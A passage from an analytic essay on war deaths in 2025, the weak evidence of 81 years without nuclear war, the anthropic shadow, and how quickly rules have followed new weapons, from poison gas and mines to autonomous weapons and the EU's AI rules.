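Uppsala University in Sweden keeps the most widely used count of current conflicts. It includes any conflict involving a state in which fighting kills at least 25 people in a year. Uppsala's *UCDP* (2026) counted 65 of these in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record and up from two in 2023. They included those between Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and India and Pakistan. Thirteen conflicts each killed at least 1,000 people in battle, the most since 1992.

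| Killed in organised violence, 2025 | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Russia–Ukraine war | at least 94,700 |
| Other battles involving a state | about 58,000 |
| Deliberate attacks on civilians | about 76,500 |
| Fights between non-state groups, such as drug cartels | about 14,500 |
| Total | about 244,600 |

The second row is calculated from the Russia–Ukraine figure, which Uppsala puts at 62 per cent of all battle deaths. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2025) gives a total of nearly 160,000 for 2024. Much of the rise since then came from Sudan, where a paramilitary force massacred civilians after taking the city of El Fasher. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), written for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, uses Uppsala's data and gives a total of more than 255,000, so even the best current figures vary by several per cent. None of these figures includes the American war with Iran that began in February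 2026.

The 244,600 deaths Uppsala counted in 2025 amount to about 3 per 100,000 people, in a world of about 8.2 billion. On Cirillo and Taleb's figures, the Second World War killed more than 500 per 100,000 in an average year. Their total includes many victims of hunger and disease, whom Uppsala leaves out, but the gap is still enormous. So by Pinker's measure the world in 2025 was still far safer than in the 1940s. The number of conflicts is a problem for a different claim, that states have nearly stopped fighting one another.

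The war in Ukraine easily meets Clauset's definition of a large war, and is probably the only war between states since 2003 that does. One such war in 22 years is no more than expected at the slow postwar rate. The war does not refute the long peace, which in its narrower sense concerns wars between the strongest states.

### What 81 quiet years prove

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but this does not prove that the risk is small. If the chance of a nuclear war were 1 per cent every year, and each year were independent of the others, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would be 0.99 to the power of 81, or 44 per cent.

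| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of a nuclear war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 39% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 3% | 8% | 95% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

The years since 1945 without nuclear war are good evidence against a high annual risk, but poor evidence for distinguishing between low ones. Somebody who in 1945 thought annual risks of 1 per cent and 3 per cent equally likely should now favour 1 per cent by about five to one. Somebody who thought 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent equally likely should favour 0.1 per cent by only about two to one, although 0.1 per cent implies a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war over the next century and 1 per cent implies a 63 per cent chance.

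The assumption of a constant risk is also wrong. If the Cuban missile crisis alone carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, the lower end of the odds Kennedy reportedly gave afterwards, and every other year carried 0.5 per cent, the chance of surviving all 81 years would be about 45 per cent, almost the same as for a steady 1 per cent. But future risk would depend mostly on whether leaders got into another such crisis. Records of crises and false alarms therefore add useful evidence to a count of years without nuclear war, because they show how close some of those years came to it.

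### The anthropic shadow

Some researchers think survival is even weaker evidence than this, because people can only study a past that left somebody alive to study it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) made this argument about asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars in *Anthropic Shadow*. They say that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate the risk of events that would have wiped out all observers.

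Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 worlds each have an even chance of a catastrophe, and that historians survive in only one in ten of the worlds it strikes. About 1,000 worlds escape, and about 100 of the others still have historians. Of these roughly 1,100 worlds with historians, only about 100, or 9 per cent, have a catastrophe in their past. A historian who took 9 per cent as the risk would be far too optimistic, because the real figure was 50 per cent. If a catastrophe always killed everybody, no historian would ever find one, however high the risk.

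In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues against the claim that estimates from the historical record are biased because only survivors can examine it. Suppose that nuclear war would kill everybody and that the yearly risk is 3 per cent. Anyone alive after 81 years is certain to find a record without nuclear war, so the record by itself proves nothing. But there was only an 8 per cent chance that anyone would be alive to read it. The chance that someone survives and finds such a record is therefore also 8 per cent, which matches the figure in the table. The bias appears only if historians count the absence of nuclear war in the record and ignore their own survival.

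Defenders of the anthropic shadow can answer that being alive is not a discovery, because nobody could have discovered that they were dead. An example from the philosopher John Leslie works against this. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, and every one of them misses. He could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online essay, also opposes correcting for the effect, though its author is extremely uncertain. The objectors seem to have the better argument, but philosophers still disagree about how people should treat their own existence as evidence.

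The dispute matters less for nuclear war than for asteroids. Even a very large nuclear war would probably leave survivors in some countries who would remember it. If historians survived in nine out of ten of the worlds struck in the earlier example, 47 per cent of the worlds with historians would record a catastrophe, close to the true rate of 50 per cent. The shadow could hide only the rare war that killed everyone, so the absence of any smaller nuclear war since 1945 is close to ordinary evidence.

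## How quickly rules followed weapons: the cases compared

Casualty figures cannot be used to separate the effect of rules from that of deterrence or luck, so this section compares the rules weapon by weapon. The table shows the number of years from each weapon's first working demonstration or use to the year governments adopted or signed a rule. As before, a rule counts as effective only if the weapon's main holders gave something up to obey it.

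| Weapon or technology | First use | First rule (years) | Effective rule (years) | What prompted the first rule | Result under stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Japan | 1543 | 1588 (45) | About 1607 (64) | End of a civil war | Held until the 1850s |
| Bombing from the air | 1849 | 1899 (50) | None by 1945 | Progress with steerable balloons | Collapsed in both world wars |
| Explosive bullets | 1857 | 1868 (11) | Unclear, as armies gave up little | Russia's own new bullet | Kept in spirit |
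| Submarines | 1864 | 1930 (66) | None | First World War | Collapsed from 1939 |
| Dynamite in Britain | 1867 | 1869 (2) | 1875 (8) | Accidents | Held through the Fenian bombings |
| Expanding bullets | About 1896 | 1899 (3) | 1907 (11) | Outcry over their use in Sudan | No proven violations |
| Modern battleships | 1906 | 1922 (16) | 1922 (16) | Cost of the naval race | Ended in 1936 |
| Poison gas | 1915 | 1899 (16 before) | 1925 (10) | Fear of new chemical shells | Held between great powers in the Second World War |
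| Germ weapons | 1940 | 1925 (15 before) | 1992 at the earliest (52) | Gas in the First World War | Soviet Union cheated for about 20 years |
| Anti-personnel mines | About 1940 | 1980 (40) | None among the main holders | Civilian injuries | Five members left in 2025–26 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1963 (18) | 1968–72 (23–27) | Fallout and the Cuban crisis | Most states stayed without them, but limits on arsenals ended in 2026 |
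| Genetic engineering in the US | 1973 | 1976 (3) | 1976 (3) | Scientists' own warning | Held, with few breaches |
| Autonomous weapons | 1990s | None | None | | |
| Synthetic DNA in the US | 2002 | 2010 (8), voluntary | None yet | A smallpox scare | Untested |
| General-purpose AI in the EU | 2020 | 2024 (4) | None yet | ChatGPT | Untested |

The first rule came after the weapon in twelve of the fifteen cases, between 2 and 66 years later, with a median of about 14 years. Eight of the rules became effective, after 3 to 64 years, and half of those took 11 years or less. These figures make governments look faster than they were, because they leave out the weapons that never got an effective rule, including bombers and submarines, which did far more damage than dumdum bullets.

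Some of the dates for effective rules are judgement calls. The date for gas is 1925 because the great powers observed the Geneva Protocol in the Second World War. But they kept their stocks, and the treaty that abolished those took effect 82 years after Ypres. For nuclear weapons, the treaty against their spread dates from 1968, and the first limits on missile launchers and missile defences date from 1972. The nuclear powers have never accepted a treaty that forbids them to use the weapons.

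Lawmakers have not become clearly faster or slower over time. The number of governments that had to agree mattered more than the period. Britain, the United States and the European Union each made a first rule within eight years when they could legislate alone. Japan took 45 years, but for most of that time it had no government able to impose one. International rules on weapons already in use took from 3 to 66 years.

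A government's institutions may also affect whether it keeps to a treaty after an enemy has broken it. Lamberth and Scharre, drawing on James Morrow's study of 48 wars, say democracies are somewhat more likely to do so, but they also quote his conclusion that one-sided restraint is rare.

### Forty-four attempts at arms control

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They call an attempt successful if it restrained how states developed, built, deployed or used a weapon, even if some states broke the rule. By that standard, 26 attempts had succeeded or mostly succeeded as of October 2022. The table sorts them by motive, using the first when Scharre and Lamberth list several.

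| Motive | Attempts | Successful or mostly so | Mixed | Short-lived or collapsed | Failed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid needless suffering | 15 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Protect civilians | 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Keep a stable balance between rivals | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit arms races | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep political control | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prevent treachery | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
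| Total | 44 | 26 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Rules against needless suffering did much better than rules to protect civilians. A likely reason is that an army can usually find another way to disable a soldier, so it loses little by giving up a bullet that hurts more. Weapons that kill many civilians, such as bombers, tend to be powerful, so armies want to keep them.

The legal form of a rule made little difference. In the First World War, the German army withdrew a saw-edged bayonet without any treaty, after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing prisoners caught with it. The superpowers also refrained from deploying neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation, without signing an agreement about them.

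Scharre and Lamberth attribute the pattern to how desirable and how feasible arms control is. Governments want it when a weapon's horror or destabilising effect seems to outweigh its military value. It is feasible when the rule is clear, armies can obey it, each side can check that the other complies, and only a few states have to agree. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but governments value them far more, so of the two, only gas has a near-universal ban.

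Earlier rules can also shape later ones in ways that have little to do with suffering. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids soldiers to use tear gas on an enemy in war, though police may use it on a crowd. Many police forces likewise carry the expanding bullets that armies gave up after 1899.

### What makes a weapon hard to control

Scharre and Lamberth built on the work of two American law professors. One of them, Watts (2015), identified six traits in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons* that affect whether states will accept rules on a weapon: how effective it is, how new it is, how widely armies have deployed it, whether doctors can treat its wounds by normal methods, how far it upsets existing power, and how notorious it is.

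Effectiveness matters most in Watts's account, especially a weapon's ability to reach enemies that nothing else can reach. Flamethrowers and other incendiaries get into bunkers, so governments have limited their use near civilians but still allow them against soldiers. Fragments that do not show up on X-rays make wounds harder to treat without helping the army much, and states readily banned them. Watts also thinks that attempts to stop weapons that threaten the powerful have nearly always failed, as with the crossbow, though Tokugawa Japan is an exception.

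Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, looked only at bans, and counted one as successful if states both enacted it and used the weapon less as a result. She found eight traits that help:

- the weapon causes unnecessary suffering
- it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians
- it is not very effective
- armies have another way to do the same job
- the ban is clear and narrow
- an earlier rule already covers the weapon or something like it
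- the public and campaigners care about it
- enough states commit themselves, including those that own the weapon

She found that most failed bans covered weapons that were both extremely effective and hard to replace. She quotes a scholar who complained in 1928 that the Hague delegates had condemned "perfectly useless free balloons" while keeping the high-explosive shell. But she thinks effective weapons can sometimes be banned, since gas has proved useful in several wars and its ban is still among the stronger ones. Scharre and Lamberth similarly note that even the threat of gas forces soldiers to fight in masks, which makes them slower and less accurate.

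These explanations risk being circular, because it is easy to say that a weapon had little military value once armies have given it up. Predictions are a fairer test, and both professors made one about autonomous weapons. Crootof found that only one of her eight traits, an active campaign, favoured a ban. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, thought states unlikely to accept specific rules in the immediate future. Ten years later they still have not. This gives the explanations some support, although predictions that arms control will fail are usually right.

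### Bans made before use

If armies resist giving up weapons they already have, lawmakers might do better to act early. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, finds that governments have banned most weapons only after seeing the harm they did in war, and treats blinding lasers as the main exception. The 1995 laser ban is often grouped with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the 1976 convention on environmental modification.

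The Outer Space Treaty forbids states to put nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction into orbit. Neither superpower had much reason to do so, because a bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times, and a missile in a silo is cheaper and easier to control. In 1969 the Soviet Union nevertheless began deploying a missile that could fly partway round the earth and approach the United States from the south. The American government accepted that this did not break the treaty, because the warhead would not complete an orbit. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit, which Russia denied. If the accusation is right, the Russian weapon is the first serious test of the treaty.

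The 1976 convention does not really belong among the early bans, because American aircraft had already seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam from 1967 to 1972 to lengthen the rainy season and turn enemy supply routes to mud. The convention bans changing the environment as a weapon where the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe", which arguably would not have covered the cloud-seeding. It applies only between its members, which numbered 77 in 2015, according to Watts. Nobody had shown that making rain won battles, so again the parties gave up little.

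The ban on blinding lasers comes closest to a real sacrifice by states. A Chinese company was advertising a portable one in 1995, and the US Army had at least ten laser systems in development, though Watts thinks these were mainly meant to disable optical equipment. The ban is also narrow. Crootof points out that it covers only lasers designed to blind permanently and exempts accidental blinding. In 2006 American soldiers in Iraq legally used lasers to dazzle drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints.

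Early bans did not always last. In 1899 governments banned gas shells before any army had a useful one, and bombs from balloons before aircraft could do much with them. Both rules failed once the weapons looked useful in a real war. Early bans on space weapons and blinding lasers have lasted, but those weapons have good substitutes. Their low military value therefore probably mattered more than the timing of the bans. Acting early may still help a little, because a weapon that no army has deployed has fewer officers and manufacturers to defend it.

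### Theories of the lag

The best-known general account is the sociologist William Ogburn's *Social Change* (1922), which argued that inventions come first and that laws and customs adjust later, after a delay he called cultural lag. American factory accidents were common by about 1870, for example, but states began to require compensation for injured workers only around 1910. Most of the cases in the comparison fit this order, but the rules on gas and germ weapons and the bans on blinding lasers and orbiting bombs do not. Ogburn's theory also does not explain why one lag should last 2 years and another 66.

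In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that can account for some of the variation. As Chesterman summarises it, acting early is easy but uncertain, while waiting makes the risks clearer and the remedy more expensive. The Hague declaration on gas shows the problem with acting early, since delegates who had never seen a gas attack wrote a rule about projectiles that did not cover gas released from cylinders. Mines show the problem with waiting. But waiting sometimes made control easier. Generals learned from the First World War that gas was disappointing, and the superpowers could limit missiles in 1972 partly because they could by then count them by satellite.

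Legal scholars call the lag between technology and law the pacing problem. In a 2011 book, the law professor Gary Marchant argued that technology is speeding up while lawmaking is slowing down. The first rules in this comparison do not show such a slowdown. Genetic engineering and general-purpose AI got theirs within four years, about as fast as dynamite did. But a technology can now change more while lawmakers work. The European Union, for example, had to add a chapter to its AI Act halfway through the legislative process.

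Trager makes the related complaint that governments react to dangerous technologies instead of anticipating them, as they need to. He blames the complexity of the problems and the difficulty of building consensus, and proposes permanent international bodies that would be ready for each new technology. Such bodies could save the years that diplomats spend setting up talks, but they would not have helped much with autonomous weapons, which governments have been discussing since 2014. Crootof is more optimistic, arguing that law "is not doomed to follow technology" if governments use it to steer development.

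The political theorist Daniel Deudney offers a different explanation in *Bounding Power* (2007). He argues that people need a common government, or something that restrains them like one, over the whole area within which they can easily destroy each other. When weapons enlarge that area, the old units become too small to protect anybody. Cannon did this to castles and small lordships, and Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have done it to states. He wants states to bind one another through mutual limits on their weapons, somewhat as the branches of a republic do, rather than form a world empire, which would be dangerous in its own way.

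The comparison gives Deudney's theory some support. British explosives law, the American rules on genetic engineering and Tokugawa gun control all worked, and in each case one authority covered nearly everyone who had the technology. Gas in the Second World War fits the theory less well, since enemies restrained each other without a common authority. The theory also doesn't specify how soon governance must catch up. States have survived 81 years with nuclear weapons under only partial limits, and Deudney can reply that they have been lucky, which is hard to refute.

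### Whether reform needs a catastrophe

Chesterman writes that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". The claim is hard to dispute for large international institutions. The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the United Nations followed the Second. The Peace of Westphalia and the Concert of Europe also came at the end of long, ruinous wars.

Rules on particular weapons have followed disasters less consistently. Russia proposed the ban on explosive bullets after its own designers had made a crueller one, not after a disaster in battle, and biologists paused their experiments before anyone had fallen ill. The Washington Naval Treaty owed more to the price of battleships than to any battle. Even when a catastrophe did occur, it was not always enough to produce an agreement. Governments discussed international control of the atomic bomb within a year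 of Hiroshima but failed to agree, and the first important treaty came after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war seventeen years later. Disasters seem to make governments willing to talk, but the terms still depend on what each would have to give up.

Chesterman cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as an exception. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the protocol in September 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. They first agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs, and in 1990 decided to end it by 2000. Every country in the United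 Nations has since joined, and production of the listed chemicals has almost stopped.

The ozone hole was a shock, but countries did not wait for mass deaths before agreeing to act. Several things made agreement on the treaty easier. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and they could sell substitutes. Members stopped trading in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. A fund helped poorer countries with the cost. Members can also tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers with a two-thirds vote, whereas a single government can block the talks on autonomous weapons.

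Some of this could work for weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members. The main difference is that a country that secretly keeps missiles may be able to defeat a neighbour that destroyed its own, whereas one that secretly makes CFCs earns some money and does a little damage to everyone. The Montreal Protocol therefore shows that governments can act quickly on a technical warning, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so at the expense of their security.

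### Weaknesses of the comparison

Fifteen cases are too few to test theories that each involve several causes, and the cases are not independent. The 1899 Hague conference produced the first rules on three of the weapons, and the First World War shaped the later rules on most of the others. The selection is also biased towards weapons that somebody tried to control. No treaty has banned the machine gun, the magazine rifle or the high-explosive shell, although the HERO study ranks all three among the great advances in killing power. Scharre and Lamberth's list has the same bias because it lists attempts at control.

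Their scoring is generous too. They call the Biological Weapons Convention "generally successful, with some exceptions", which treats the whole Soviet programme as an exception. They give the Mine Ban Treaty the same grade, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. Several of the 26 successes concern places where hardly anyone wanted weapons, such as Antarctica, the moon and the seabed. In 2022 they also scored the limits on long-range nuclear forces as a success, but the last of those limits expired in February 2026. Stricter scoring could easily cut the 26 to fewer than 20.

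The starting date also makes a large difference. The lag for submarines falls from 66 years to 16 if the count begins in 1914, when one first sank a merchant ship, instead of 1864, when one first sank a warship. The rule on bombing goes from 50 years late to 12 years early if the count begins with the first bomb dropped from an aeroplane. Counting explosive bullets from the Russian version of 1863 shortens their lag to 5 years, and counting general-purpose AI from ChatGPT in 2022 shortens its lag to 2. Changing only these four starting dates lowers the median time to a first rule from about 14 years to 8.
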